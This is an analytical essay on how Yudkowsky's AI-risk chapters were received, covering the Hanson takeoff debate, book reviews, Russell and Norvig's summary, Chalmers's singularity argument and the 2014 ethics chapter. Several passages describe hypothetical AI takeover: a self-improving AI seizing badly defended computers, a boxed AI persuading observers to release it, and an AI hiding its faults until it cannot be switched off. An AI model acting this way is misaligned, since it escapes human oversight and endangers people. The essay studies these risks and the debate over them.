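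Yudkowsky compared an AI's self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Someone who spends $10 of interest every year has received $30 after three years, so the total grows linearly. Reinvesting the interest makes the money grow exponentially, because the interest earns interest too. The equation changes from y = m·t to dy/dt = m·y, whose solution is y = e^(m·t). He thought an AI's real course would have too many jumps and bottlenecks for such equations to predict. But he concluded that a self-improving AI would almost certainly either stall or improve very rapidly, because steady growth at a speed people could follow would require an unlikely balance between feedback and growing difficulty. EURISKO, an early program that revised some of its own rules of thumb, had made a few improvements and then stalled.

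The balance is less delicate than he suggests. For example, if the rate of growth equals the square root of the current level, a system that starts at 1 reaches 36 after 10 units of time and 2,601 after 100. Its growth neither stalls nor explodes, and each doubling takes longer than the last. Many other assumptions about growing difficulty give similar curves.

Yudkowsky argued that evolution showed no sign of this kind of difficulty. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it, and a human brain does not need a hundred times the computing power of a chimpanzee's. This is good evidence about the road to human intelligence, but the disagreement is about what happens beyond the human level, which evolution has not passed.

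He also thought that an AI improving too slowly could get past the threshold by acquiring more hardware, much as extra uranium can make a pile critical. It might take over badly defended computers or earn money to rent others. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it improve only ten times as fast, every later improvement would run on all the new machines.

Hanson also doubted the step from computing to physical power. When Yudkowsky's path to nanotechnology came up in the debate, Hanson replied that it might take more than a few mail-order proteins to take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, are already fairly general molecular factories and can copy themselves. Hanson said he was only pointing out how much intelligence this assumed, since a week-old machine that had done nothing visible except order some proteins would have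 to know how to build an industry more powerful than everyone else's.

These exchanges reflected a disagreement about evidence. Hanson relied on ideas about innovation that economists had tested for decades, and he objected that Yudkowsky had worked out his own theory and tested it on very little. He tried to test it himself, reasoning that if the biggest advances come from changes in how a process of improvement works, writing and science should have caused the great jumps in growth. But few early farmers could write, and scientific thinking had appeared in many places without causing an industrial revolution.

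Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant to predict economic growth. Better weapons, for example, can take great ingenuity and still leave fewer people alive. This defends the theory against Hanson's test but leaves it with little historical support. Hanson's historical evidence is also thin. It covers only a few transitions, all produced by evolution or human brains, so it cannot rule out a sudden jump by a very different kind of mind. That may justify a probability above 10% for such a jump, but Yudkowsky based the chapter's strategy on the much stronger claim that sharp jumps were the most likely outcome.

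## What reviewers said of the 2008 volume

Robin Hanson examined the AI chapter's argument far more closely than any known reviewer of the book. The reviewers had 22 chapters to cover, including the editors' introduction, so a 1,000-word review divided evenly would give each about 45 words. A risk researcher, an anonymous writer for disaster specialists, a law professor and a blogger all touched on Yudkowsky's work. *Nature* also reviewed the volume, but philosophy and computing journals seem not to have reviewed it.

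### A risk without a probability

Seth Baum wrote *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks* for the journal *Risk Analysis*. He was then in the geography department and an ethics institute at Pennsylvania State University, and he later worked on AI risk. He gives each of Yudkowsky's chapters one sentence. He writes that Chapter 5 reviews the psychology of bias that Kahneman, Tversky and others pioneered, and that Chapter 15 discusses AI, which is "very difficult to assess" but might eventually destroy humanity or, if "Friendly", protect it from every other global catastrophe.

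This is a fair summary of the AI chapter's two possible outcomes, but it leaves out Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting either. Baum doesn't mention Yudkowsky or the Singularity Institute, but he doesn't name anyone who wrote the 13 chapters on particular risks.

Baum was especially glad that the editors had included "exotic" risks such as AI and nanotechnology, which lacked strong institutional support for research. He thought their likelihoods very hard to estimate and warned that people might ignore them and that doing so could be dangerous. But he also defined risk as probability multiplied by magnitude, so the strength of his warning depends on those likelihoods. With about 6.7 billion people alive in 2008, a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction would have meant 6.7 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-billion chance about seven. Baum did not discuss whether Yudkowsky's argument helps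 to decide between such probabilities.

He regretted that the book did not cover methods for assessing expert opinion, such as the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise theirs. Such a survey could have shown readers how far the book's contributors disagreed, as Hanson and Yudkowsky did about whether a single AI would suddenly gain overwhelming power. It could not have produced a reliable probability for AI, given the evidence of expert overconfidence in the biases chapter. Baum thought that studying many risks together would bring out disputes among experts, but his example was the safety of particle accelerators, not AI.

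His two criticisms of the writing were that several chapters had missing references and that some were clearly more authoritative than others. He did not name the chapters, so neither criticism is specific to Yudkowsky.

The lack of reliable numbers made another reviewer more sceptical. Craig Lerner, a professor and associate dean at George Mason University's law school, wrote *Risky Business* for the conservative readers of The American Spectator. He calls the essays "learned and generally balanced" but opens with predicted disasters that never happened. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich had predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and in 1975 *Newsweek* had published concerns about a little ice age.

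These failures are good evidence against confident forecasts that give dates. They are weaker evidence against predictions of extinction, because nobody would be alive to see that such a prediction had been correct. Ćirković makes a related point in his chapter of the volume, that people easily underestimate such events because their past cannot contain one. This does not excuse Ehrlich, because many people would have survived the famine he predicted and could have confirmed it.

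Lerner also doubts that cost-benefit analysis works when the numbers are so speculative. His example comes from the chapter by Richard Posner, who values human extinction at $600 trillion and guesses that the annual chance of a particular accelerator disaster is one in 10 million. Lerner thinks the product is probably larger than the expected cost of Iran getting an atomic bomb within a year or two. But $600 trillion divided by 10 million is only $60 million a year, so the example is weaker than he suggests. His general doubt applies better to AI, for which the volume's editors did not even guess at a number.

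### Hostile machines and new weapons

In an unsigned notice in *Disaster Prevention and Management* (June 2009), the reviewer mentions the subject of the AI chapter only in the phrase "hostile artificial intelligence run amok", part of a list of "very large, very unlikely hazards" that also includes asteroids, nuclear terrorism and an invasion from space. The reviewer gives more attention to the invasion, setting out three conditions for an interstellar war, one of which is that it could be fought over such distances.

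The machine Yudkowsky describes harms people in pursuit of some other goal and neither hates nor loves them, so "hostile" is the wrong word for it. Engineers who test an AI only for malice could approve one that has none but still has a disastrous goal. The reviewer also gives no reason for calling the risk very unlikely, and Yudkowsky would have disagreed.

Lerner treats AI mainly as a source of weapons. He thinks AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology may lead to weapons far more powerful than anything people can now imagine. He quotes Yudkowsky's joke about the falling IQ needed to destroy the world and uses it to warn about rogue scientists and angry teenagers who want to do so. He doubts that any government could watch them all.

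The AI chapter is more concerned with builders who mean well. A government that tried to prevent the disaster by looking for people with bad intentions would overlook these builders. The two worries overlap because cheaper computers would help both malicious and careless builders.

Lerner mentions Yudkowsky again when he discusses the physicist Enrico Fermi's question of why nobody has seen any sign of alien civilisations. He credits Yudkowsky with suggesting that a technological breakthrough may run out of control and cause a catastrophe. AI is a poor explanation for the lack of signs, because a machine that destroyed its makers and then collected as much matter as it could would be at least as easy to see as they were.

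Lerner fears that schemes to dim the sun or set up a world government could backfire, as when Australia imported cane toads in 1935 to control a beetle and ended up with a worse pest. He would rather accept some risk of catastrophe than pursue "quixotic—or worse—plans to secure our species forever". Of the objections in his review, this one bears most directly on Yudkowsky's plan to protect humanity with a superintelligent machine. That plan is surely one of the boldest of its kind in the book, and a mistake in the machine's goals could be much harder to undo than the introduction of the toads. Yudkowsky would probably reply that someone will build a powerful AI anyway, so refusing to build a friendly one does not avoid the danger. Lerner does not address this argument because he does not discuss Friendly AI.

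Mike Treder, who wrote the volume's nanotechnology chapter with Chris Phoenix, soon responded to the review in *American Spectator reviews Catastrophic Risks* (Treder 2009). He complains that Lerner's doubts about climate science and his libertarian politics took up space that the book's other threats deserved. He also objects to the closing religious message, in which Lerner compares plans for humanity's permanent safety to the Tower of Babel. Treder reprints the passage about AI and new weapons without comment.

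### Peter McCluskey on speed and the first mover

Peter McCluskey, who had commented on the draft of the AI chapter, is the only known reviewer to assess its reasoning. In his blog post *Book review*, McCluskey (2008) calls it probably the most important chapter in the volume, because few of the people trying to create an AI seem to understand the possibilities it describes. He finds some of its claims about how fast an AI could take over the world implausible. But he thinks its conclusion requires only that the first AI have an important advantage over later ones, and that this advantage depends only weakly on speed.

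He is right that the AI chapter's argument does not depend on a takeover within a week. An AI that took ten years to become dominant could still determine what happened afterwards. Humans took far longer than that to outdo their closest relatives, an example Yudkowsky himself uses.

But slower growth requires a longer lead. A five-year lead when AI systems double in ability every year gives the same advantage as a five-week lead when they double every week. In five years rivals can copy a design or hire the people who made it, and governments can intervene. If growth were slow, a first mover would need a way to keep its advantage, such as secrecy or control over the supply of chips, and McCluskey does not suggest one.

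Speed also affects how much the builders can learn along the way. Yudkowsky wanted a small group to get the design right on the first try because he expected little time for corrections. If an AI took ten years to become dominant, people could discover some of its faults while they could still switch it off, unless the AI hid them. McCluskey's defence therefore supports the claim that the first AI might matter more than later ones, but gives much less support to the claim that its builders would have only one chance.

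### The biases chapter as a guide to everyday judgement

Readers praised the biases chapter more readily, often for reasons that had little to do with global risks. The reviewer in *Disaster Prevention and Management* calls the volume "remarkably entertaining and readable" and gives this chapter as the example. The reviewer mentions no other chapter by title and, apart from the editors, names only one contributor, Yudkowsky, introduced as a research fellow at the Singularity Institute.

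The reviewer concludes from the chapter that people tend to underestimate these risks and that their biases are difficult, perhaps impossible, to overcome. The evidence doesn't fully support either point. People overestimated rare, dramatic causes of death, and training made one group less overconfident. Yudkowsky's advice to put someone who knows about bias on every committee would make little sense if nothing could be done about bias.

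The other reviewers said less about the psychology. McCluskey does not mention the chapter. Lerner remarks only that several contributors blame cognitive biases for the lack of precautions against improbable disasters.

The warmest praise came before publication from Ben Casnocha, a young entrepreneur and friend of Yudkowsky, who had given him the draft. Casnocha (2007), in *Heuristics and Biases*, calls it the best discussion of the subject he has read and summarises it under ten headings. He applies anchoring to salary negotiations, where the first figure someone names can set the range. He also repeats Yudkowsky's point that start-up investors should consider both the chance that everything goes right and the chance that a single failure ruins the company.

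He picks out an experiment on terrorism insurance. Researchers asked one group how much they would pay to cover a flight from Thailand to the United States, a second group about the round trip, and a third about the whole visit to Thailand. The average offer fell as the coverage grew, apparently because a particular flight is easier to picture than a whole trip. People make the same error when they think a flood after an earthquake is more likely than a flood from any cause.

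Casnocha's summary does not mention human extinction, and the finance blog Naked Capitalism likewise used the draft that year to think about markets. Casnocha also repeats the chapter's weakest claim about bystanders, that a larger crowd makes it less likely that anyone will help. The seizure experiment does not support this claim, and later recordings of street conflicts suggest the opposite. Readers who trusted the chapter as an introduction could not easily tell this claim from the well-supported ones around it.

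The Zenpundit blogger, in an undated post titled *Judgment Day*, calls the paper very interesting but notes that others had already made a number of its points. This is to be expected, since Yudkowsky was summarising other people's experiments. The blogger considers the paper alongside a post from Kent's Imperative, a blog about intelligence work, whose writer attacks the hope that organisational structures and measurements can replace analysts' fallible judgement. That writer argues that most recent intelligence failures came from a lack of imagination rather than a lack of precision.

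This shows a limit of the biases chapter. Someone who knows the research can correct an inflated estimate for a disaster already on the list, but needs some other skill to think of a missing one. The forecasters in Istanbul who did not think of an invasion of Poland may have lacked that skill.

### What the lack of criticism can show

The publisher's quotations make it look as though the book had more reviews than it did. A bookseller's page for the 2011 paperback quotes the *Natural Hazards Observer*, a newsletter for disaster researchers, as calling the volume "remarkably entertaining and readable" and "risk assessment meets science fiction". The same phrases appear in the notice in *Disaster Prevention and Management*. One publication almost certainly reprinted the other's text, and most likely the journal reprinted the newsletter's, so the two count as one review.

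The same page quotes *Nature*'s judgement that the book "works well". The sentence praises the volume as a whole and does not mention AI, so it does not show that the reviewer found Yudkowsky's argument convincing.

REF's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, part of Britain's national assessment of university research, later listed the volume among Bostrom's publications. In it, Oxford cites "the place of publication" as evidence of the work's quality. Relying on the publisher's reputation may be reasonable for a body that has to judge thousands of publications, but it cannot replace examining a particular chapter.

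A reviewer's silence about the AI argument is also weak evidence about whether it is sound. None of the reviewers wrote as an AI researcher, and a short review of a long book leaves out most of its arguments, good or bad. Suppose a reviewer would ignore a sound argument 90% of the time and a flawed one 85% of the time. One reviewer's silence would then multiply the odds that the argument is sound by about 1.06 (0.90/0.85), and the silence of three independent reviewers would multiply them by only about 1.19.

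The reviewers' silence shows that inclusion in the book did not bring the AI chapter the expert criticism it had missed before publication. Hanson had raised objections, but on a mailing list that few readers of *Risk Analysis* or *Nature* would have seen.

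## How textbooks and philosophers took up the AI chapter, 2009–2013

More students probably learned of the AI chapter from a textbook than from *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, summarise it in the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, released in 2009. According to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), which quotes the passage at length, 1,200 universities used the textbook, and it was the 22nd most cited publication in computer science.

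### Russell and Norvig's summary

The passage comes near the end of the book, in a section on the ethics and risks of AI. Russell and Norvig give one or two paragraphs each to five risks, including lost jobs and a loss of accountability. They then spend three and a half pages on the possibility that success in AI might end the human race.

They see three ways an AI system could be more dangerous than ordinary software. It may misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system wrongly detects an attack and launches a counterattack. Its builders may give it the wrong utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes. Or its learning may lead to behaviour that nobody intended. They consider this third danger the most serious, and unique to AI.

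Their example of a wrong utility function is an AI that tries to minimise total human suffering over time. People will always find some way to suffer, even in paradise, so the AI does best by killing everyone as soon as possible. If suffering now scores 100 points a year and the AI could reduce this to 1, a thousand years of near-paradise would still add up to 1,000 points, while a world without people would score zero. Yudkowsky would call this a philosophical failure, because the AI does exactly what its builders asked.

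Russell and Norvig then report that Yudkowsky wants designers to build in friendliness from the start, and to recognise that their designs may be flawed and that the robot will learn and change. This is reasonably close to what he wrote. But they conclude that the challenge is one of "mechanism design", in which AI systems evolve under "a system of checks and balances" and have utility functions that stay friendly as they change.

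Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people who pursue their own interests still produce a good result. In one kind of auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Someone who thinks a painting is worth $100 gains nothing by bidding $90. If the best rival bid is $80, they pay $80 either way, and if it is $95, they lose a painting they could have bought for $95. The designer of the auction takes the bidders' wishes as given and changes the rules.

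Yudkowsky wanted to choose the AI's goals. He also thought one AI might get so far ahead that no other system could restrain it, so checks and balances would not work in that case. In *Singularity and Friendly AI in the dominant AI*, a LessWrong discussion, a reader objected to Russell and Norvig's summary for this reason. Another reader defended it as a simplification for students. The first replied that Russell and Norvig had explained mechanism design for five pages earlier in the book, so they had either misunderstood Yudkowsky or disagreed with him without telling their readers.

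The reader who raised this objection was right about what Yudkowsky wrote, but preferred the textbook's version. They argued that a coalition of people and machines could recruit rogue AIs, while a single ruling AI would have to defeat them. That could work if no rogue AI is strong enough to ignore the coalition, but Yudkowsky doubted that condition would hold.

Russell and Norvig also define friendliness too narrowly, as a desire not to harm humans. A machine that did nothing would meet that definition. Yudkowsky wanted a friendly AI to help people as well, above all by protecting them from other catastrophes.

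Russell and Norvig add their own argument against giving an AI a "static utility function". If someone had built a very powerful AI in 1800 with the morals of the time, it would now be fighting to bring back slavery and take the vote from women. But an AI that revises its own values might go wrong too. It could notice that people feel free to kill insects partly because insect brains are primitive, and conclude that it is allowed to kill people because their brains are primitive compared with its own.

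Yudkowsky and colleagues used nearly the same example about 1800 in their 2010 paper, which lists the textbook in its references. As in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, they suggested programming the AI to follow the instructions people would give if they knew more and thought faster. This goal never changes, but the actions that serve it do, just as a lawyer whose only aim is to follow the law gives new advice when the law changes. Russell and Norvig's argument therefore works against a fixed list of moral rules but not against every fixed goal. Their insect example is harder to answer, because an AI that learns values by studying people could still draw the wrong lesson from their behavior.

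Wikipedia's article *Friendly artificial intelligence*, as archived in January 2013, explains Yudkowsky's term by quoting the textbook's summary, which says he saw the problem as one of mechanism design.

In the fourth edition, published in 2020, Russell and Norvig dropped their earlier assumption that designers give a machine a fixed objective. Instead, the machine may be uncertain about what people want and has to learn it. This approach is closer to Yudkowsky's concern with an AI's goals than checks and balances are, though he wanted builders to get those goals right before the AI became powerful.

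### How David Chalmers set out the premises

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, had followed the Institute's ideas for years. He recalls in *The Singularity: A Reply* that he found the term "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. An invitation to speak at the Institute's 2009 Singularity Summit prompted him to write about the idea. In *The Singularity*, published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, Chalmers (2010) regrets that discussion of it had mostly taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at the Institute's workshops. He suspects that the idea's speculative flavour had put academics off.

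Chalmers cites the AI chapter only once, as an example of a proposal for "provably friendly AI". By this he means systems that people can prove will always have benign values and pass them on to every system they create. He thinks it optimistic to expect the first advanced AI to be built this way, but considers it an ideal to aim for. Yudkowsky was more tentative in the chapter, suggesting only that proofs might keep an AI's goals stable.

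He makes more use of the Institute's online writings. For a fuller treatment of AI values he sends readers to *Creating Friendly AI*, although Yudkowsky had asked in 2006 that links to that text point to the AI chapter instead. He also credits a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, which Yudkowsky had since marked obsolete, with a concise argument about speed. If AIs design computer chips and double their own speed after two years, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The total never exceeds four years, so speed would become infinite within that time if physics allowed it.

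Chalmers's main contribution was to break the argument into premises that people could dispute separately. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
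3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each step assumes that nothing prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities to create others. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon" means within decades. These long timescales make the conclusion much easier to defend than Yudkowsky's claim about sharp jumps, which might take weeks. Chalmers thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

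He supports the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate. For the second, he argues that people can usually improve a method once it works. A better simulation of a brain is only a more accurate copy of the same mind, but programmers could improve a learning algorithm or let it learn for longer.

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the first designer. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5%, then 2.5%, and keep halving, intelligence will never rise more than about 21% above its starting level.

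Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor had left open whether the gains would diminish. Chalmers states the assumption that they would not, but offers only modest support for it. His main evidence is that Alan Turing could design a computer while an average person would design "nothing of importance", even though the difference between them is small on a scale that includes mice. But Turing could draw on generations of mathematics, so the example doesn't show how much of a design depends on the designer's intelligence.

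Chalmers also asks what follows if there is no single quality called intelligence. The argument then needs some ability, such as programming skill, that helps a system build others with more of it. That ability must also correlate with the ones people care about, such as doing science or waging war. Yudkowsky had treated general intelligence as the source of nearly all human power, so he had less reason to separate these abilities. Hanson questions the correlation between such abilities when he doubts that a machine good at improving itself would also have the skills to build a new industry.

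Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion is a lack of motivation, since people might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ might decide not to build a successor. An AI that could improve itself might not want to, just as an AI that could bake giant cheesecakes might not want to bake them. Omohundro's argument that self-improvement helps with almost any goal is one reason to expect that it would want to.

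### Hume, Kant and locked boxes

Another hidden premise concerns values. Yudkowsky held that the power of an optimization process does not determine its target. Chalmers connects this to David Hume, who thought that a perfectly rational being could have any values. Immanuel Kant thought that reason favours some values and that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right and greater intelligence makes a being more rational, an intelligence explosion might produce machines that are both more intelligent and far more moral than people.

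Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain. He points out that even Kant's view would give limited comfort, because the kind of reason Kant had in mind might not come with skill at science or planning. Perfectly moral machines could also disagree with human beings about what should happen to humanity. Whether Hume or Kant is right still matters for the AI chapter, because Yudkowsky's case for choosing an AI's goals deliberately is weaker if intelligent machines would correct bad goals on their own.

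Yudkowsky had put no trust in restraining an AI by force. Chalmers proposes building early systems inside a simulated world, where people could study them before giving them access to the real one. He concedes that this would not hold a superintelligence, because anyone observing it receives information from it, and it could work out what to show them to get itself released. He cites Yudkowsky's 2002 experiments, in which one person played a confined AI and tried to talk another into letting it out. Chalmers still thinks confinement could help with the first, weaker systems. His plan is useful if machines are intelligent enough to reveal their values for some time before they can escape, and a very sudden jump in intelligence would leave little or no such time.

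### Twenty-six commentaries and one neglected premise

The journal later published 26 commentaries on the paper, by writers who included nine philosophers and eight AI researchers. This was far more expert attention than the reviewers of the 2008 volume had given to AI. By Chalmers's count, about four commentators fully endorsed the claim that a singularity was likely, about 11 were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were wholly sceptical. Only three of those seven engaged with his arguments in detail.

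Chalmers was disappointed that none of them concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he thought his case might largely depend on it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott came close, objecting that a series of ever smaller improvements could approach a limit. Chalmers answered that he had specified a minimum gain in every generation. This answers the logical point, but critics can still ask why there should be one.

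He also repeats a parody he heard from a teacher in one of his audiences. In it, people train a "superteacher" who is better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, including teaching teachers. The superteacher could then train an even better one, and an "explosion" of teaching would follow. Few people would expect this, presumably because pupils' brains limit what even an excellent teacher can achieve. Good's argument has the same form, so it depends on whether machine design escapes such limits.

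Chalmers's *The singularity* became a standard reference. Its Australian National University page lists 427 citations, an undated count from the SciVal database. But those citations show interest in Chalmers's version of the argument, which a reader could follow without reading the AI chapter.

### The 2012 reprint and Colin Allen's commentary

In 2012 the academic publisher Springer released *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection whose editors wanted to turn talk of a singularity into a coherent, falsifiable claim. Yudkowsky's contribution, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), is essentially a shortened version of the AI chapter. It begins with the same sentences and includes the cheesecake fallacy, the tank example and the two kinds of failure. It is 15 pages long instead of 38 and cites nothing published after 2004.

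Yudkowsky seems to have returned to the 2006 draft, because a footnote mentions that Hibbard had replaced his 2001 proposal with a newer one, a detail in the draft but not in the 2008 book. Yudkowsky also almost certainly cut the argument about speed, since the reference list omits Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, the source of the story about Fermi's reactor.

The editors printed the piece with a critical commentary by the philosopher Colin Allen. He and Wendell Wallach had written *Moral Machines* (2009), a book about teaching robots right from wrong. Allen accepts that designers should avoid choosing the wrong target and should not trust a system outside the conditions in which they have tested it. But he compares this advice to the stockbroker's "buy low, sell high", which is true but gives no practical help. He had heard the story of the tanks more than 25 years earlier and did not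 find it enlightening.

Allen also thinks Yudkowsky misdescribes engineering. Engineers adapt, test and refine existing machines rather than simply choosing a target and calculating a design that will hit it, so the risks depend on what they start from. An AI that reasons from explicit rules may fail differently from one that learns from examples, and an AI developed from self-driving cars may be dangerous in different ways from one developed from military robots. Allen complains that Yudkowsky asks readers to "flash forward" to a superhuman AI without explaining how it came about.

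Allen's strongest complaint is that Yudkowsky leaves out relevant literature. Researchers had proposed specific designs for well-behaved machines since 2004, and Allen wanted to know whether Yudkowsky thought any of them were on the right track. A chapter written in 2006 could reasonably say that there was little to cite, but that was no longer true by 2012, and Yudkowsky gave no other reason for the omission.

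The complaint about the sudden leap to superhuman AI is only partly fair to Yudkowsky's wider argument. He had discussed at length how a machine might improve itself, but he left that discussion out of the reprint. Even in the full chapter, though, he describes growth in general terms and does not specify what kind of system would start it, so Allen could not have learned from it whether to worry more about cars or military robots.

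Allen does not answer Yudkowsky's main worry about testing. In the example of the smiling faces, the AI behaves well in every test because it is still too weak to do anything else. More testing and refinement would not reveal the problem unless engineers could examine the AI's goals directly or safely imitate the conditions in which it would misbehave. Allen also understates Yudkowsky's message by taking it to be that people should be neither terrified nor naive. Yudkowsky thought a powerful AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone. Recognizing the cheesecake fallacy rules out one bad argument for that conclusion, but not his other reasons for it.

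### What other writers cited the chapter for

Russell and Norvig discussed the chapter's content, while Chalmers cited it for a position that some people held. Other writers often engaged with it less closely. Researchers connected with the Institute later included it in a list beginning with Samuel Butler in 1863, to show that many people had thought AI might be catastrophic. Such a citation is evidence that Yudkowsky raised the risk, but not that anyone had checked his reasoning. The same researchers also cited his definition of intelligence in terms of optimization, which someone can find useful without accepting his forecasts.

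Yudkowsky and colleagues recommend the chapter as a general overview of catastrophic risks from AI. They concede more openly than he had that diminishing returns could slow an intelligence explosion. They still expect fast growth, partly because there might be enough spare hardware to run many copies of the first capable system.

The philosopher's version of the argument also reached a general audience through an article in the magazine-style philosophy journal *Think* by Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the Institute, and Bostrom. *Why we need friendly AI* argues that an AI would realise that people do not want it to take their resources, and would therefore see them as a threat to its goals. The AI chapter had not developed this reason for conflict.

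Citation counts would be a poor measure of the chapter's influence. Some authors list the 2008 chapter and the 2012 reprint as separate works, which counts much of the same text twice. People could also read the argument without the book, because Yudkowsky (2008) offered the draft free on his website under a licence that let anyone copy it unaltered.

### What the Institute wanted from academic publication

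The Institute's staff valued academic papers mainly as a way to get other people to do the research. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that the Institute was too small to do all the necessary work itself. They planned to write papers that would "seed" research programmes on stable goals, brain simulation and models of AI risk, and they invited outside researchers to join as co-authors.

On LessWrong, one reader of *Singularity and Friendly AI in the dominant AI* said the textbook passage was the biggest boost to Friendly AI's legitimacy they could think of. MIRI was also happy to see its work get "such mainstream academic exposure", but did not mention that the summary differs from what Yudkowsky had written.

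Yudkowsky had warned in the AI chapter that popularity has drawbacks. While Friendly AI was unfashionable, he wrote, people could at least assume that anyone who discussed it was genuinely interested. He feared that if a lot of money reached a field that was not ready to solve its problem, it would produce a mess of false solutions. The textbook passage illustrates a smaller drawback of the same kind, since it made the term Friendly AI familiar to many students but attached it to a method Yudkowsky had not proposed.

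## The 2014 handbook chapter on the ethics of AI

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* covers algorithms that approve loans, the safety of general-purpose AI, and what people would owe to a machine that could suffer. Only about a quarter of the chapter deals with superintelligence. It also leaves out the term "Friendly AI", which Yudkowsky had used for a decade. When the draft appeared, a reader reported in *LINK*, a discussion on LessWrong, that they had searched it for the word "friendly" and found nothing.

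### How the chapter came about

Bostrom posted the draft on his website. The title page of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011) gives 2011 as the year the handbook would appear. In 2012 a LessWrong post about the Institute's research, *Three new papers on AI risk*, listed the chapter among that year's publications. An update to the post then moved it to 2013, citing "the endless delays of the academic publishing world". Cambridge University Press published the hardback on 12 June 2014, and a week later the Institute, by then renamed MIRI, announced it in *New chapter in Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

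Bostrom and Yudkowsky seem to have changed little in the chapter before it was printed. One difference is in the suggested reading. The copy on the Institute's website, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, recommends a 2004 paper by Bostrom on how uploaded minds might evolve. The printed version, *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (2014), recommends his new book *Superintelligence* instead.

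The 2012 post counts the chapter as peer reviewed, along with both of Yudkowsky's 2008 chapters, but does not identify their reviewers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thank the handbook's editors for detailed comments and the philosopher Rebecca Roache for research assistance, but mention no referees.

The editors, Keith Frankish and William Ramsey, work on the philosophy of mind and aimed the handbook at non-specialists. In their *Introduction* (2014), they call AI "a critical branch of cognitive science". According to the bookseller Fishpond, the ethics chapter comes last, after robotics and artificial life, in a part called "Extensions". Most of the handbook's readers probably wanted to know how minds and machines work, unlike readers of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, who had chosen a book about disasters. That may be one reason why Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss consciousness at length and say little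 about extinction.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not say who wrote which parts of the chapter. A reader on LessWrong guessed that Bostrom wrote the two parts on moral status and unusual minds and that Yudkowsky wrote the other three. Nobody in the discussion confirmed this, but it is plausible because the part on superintelligence reuses examples and whole calculations from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI.

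### The bank that does not know its applicants' race

The chapter begins with an imaginary bank that uses machine learning software, which finds patterns in past examples, to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues the bank for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm isn't given applicants' race. But the bank's approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. In a test with ten real applicants whom a panel of human judges considers equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

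Luck would be a poor explanation for this result, even with only ten applicants. If five were white and five black, an algorithm that chose five at random would have a 1 in 252 chance of picking exactly the white ones.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest that the algorithm may be using the addresses of applicants who were born in poor areas or used to live there. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 80% of black applicants and 20% of white applicants have lived in such areas, and the algorithm approves 30% of applicants who have and 70% of those who have not. It treats black and white applicants with the same kind of address history identically, but it approves 38% of black applicants (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70%) and 62% of white applicants. Hiding race from the algorithm does not prevent this, because addresses partly reveal race.

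An auditor's chance of discovering why applicants' race affects the result depends on how the algorithm works. An auditor can read a decision tree, which reaches its answer through explicit questions, or a Bayesian network, which sets out how one fact changes the probability of another. With a complicated neural network, or a program that evolved through random variation, finding the cause may be almost impossible.

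Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that an algorithm raises new ethical problems when it takes over a human job with a social side, because people rightly expect it to meet the standards they applied to the person who did it before. They see no such problems in building a robot arm that avoids crushing people, which is difficult but no more morally fraught than making a fire-resistant sofa.

Transparency and predictability are two of those standards. Judges follow earlier decisions partly so that people can write contracts knowing how a court will treat them. Courts exist to give people a stable setting in which to plan their lives as well as to find the best possible answer, though an engineer used to replacing old designs with better ones might find this odd. An algorithm that decides about loans or benefits should provide the same stability.

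Such algorithms must also resist manipulation. Software that scans airline luggage for weapons has to work even when people search for its weaknesses, such as an object whose shape makes the software miss a pistol packed beside it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that resistance to manipulation is a central concern in computer security, but that machine learning journals then focused more on running algorithms on larger computers.

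Finally, people need to be able to audit a system and find out who is responsible when it fails. Officials already hide behind procedures that spread blame so widely that no one is held responsible. An algorithm that obviously has no personal interest in the outcome would protect them even better. Giving officials the power to overrule it may not help much, because they will be blamed if they overrule it and turn out to be wrong, but can blame the algorithm if they follow its advice.

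These demands are sensible, but they can conflict, and the chapter gives no advice on what to do when they do. If the bank publishes its exact rules, honest applicants can predict its decisions, but dishonest ones learn which details to fake. An algorithm that copied the bank's past decisions would be very predictable but would preserve any past discrimination.

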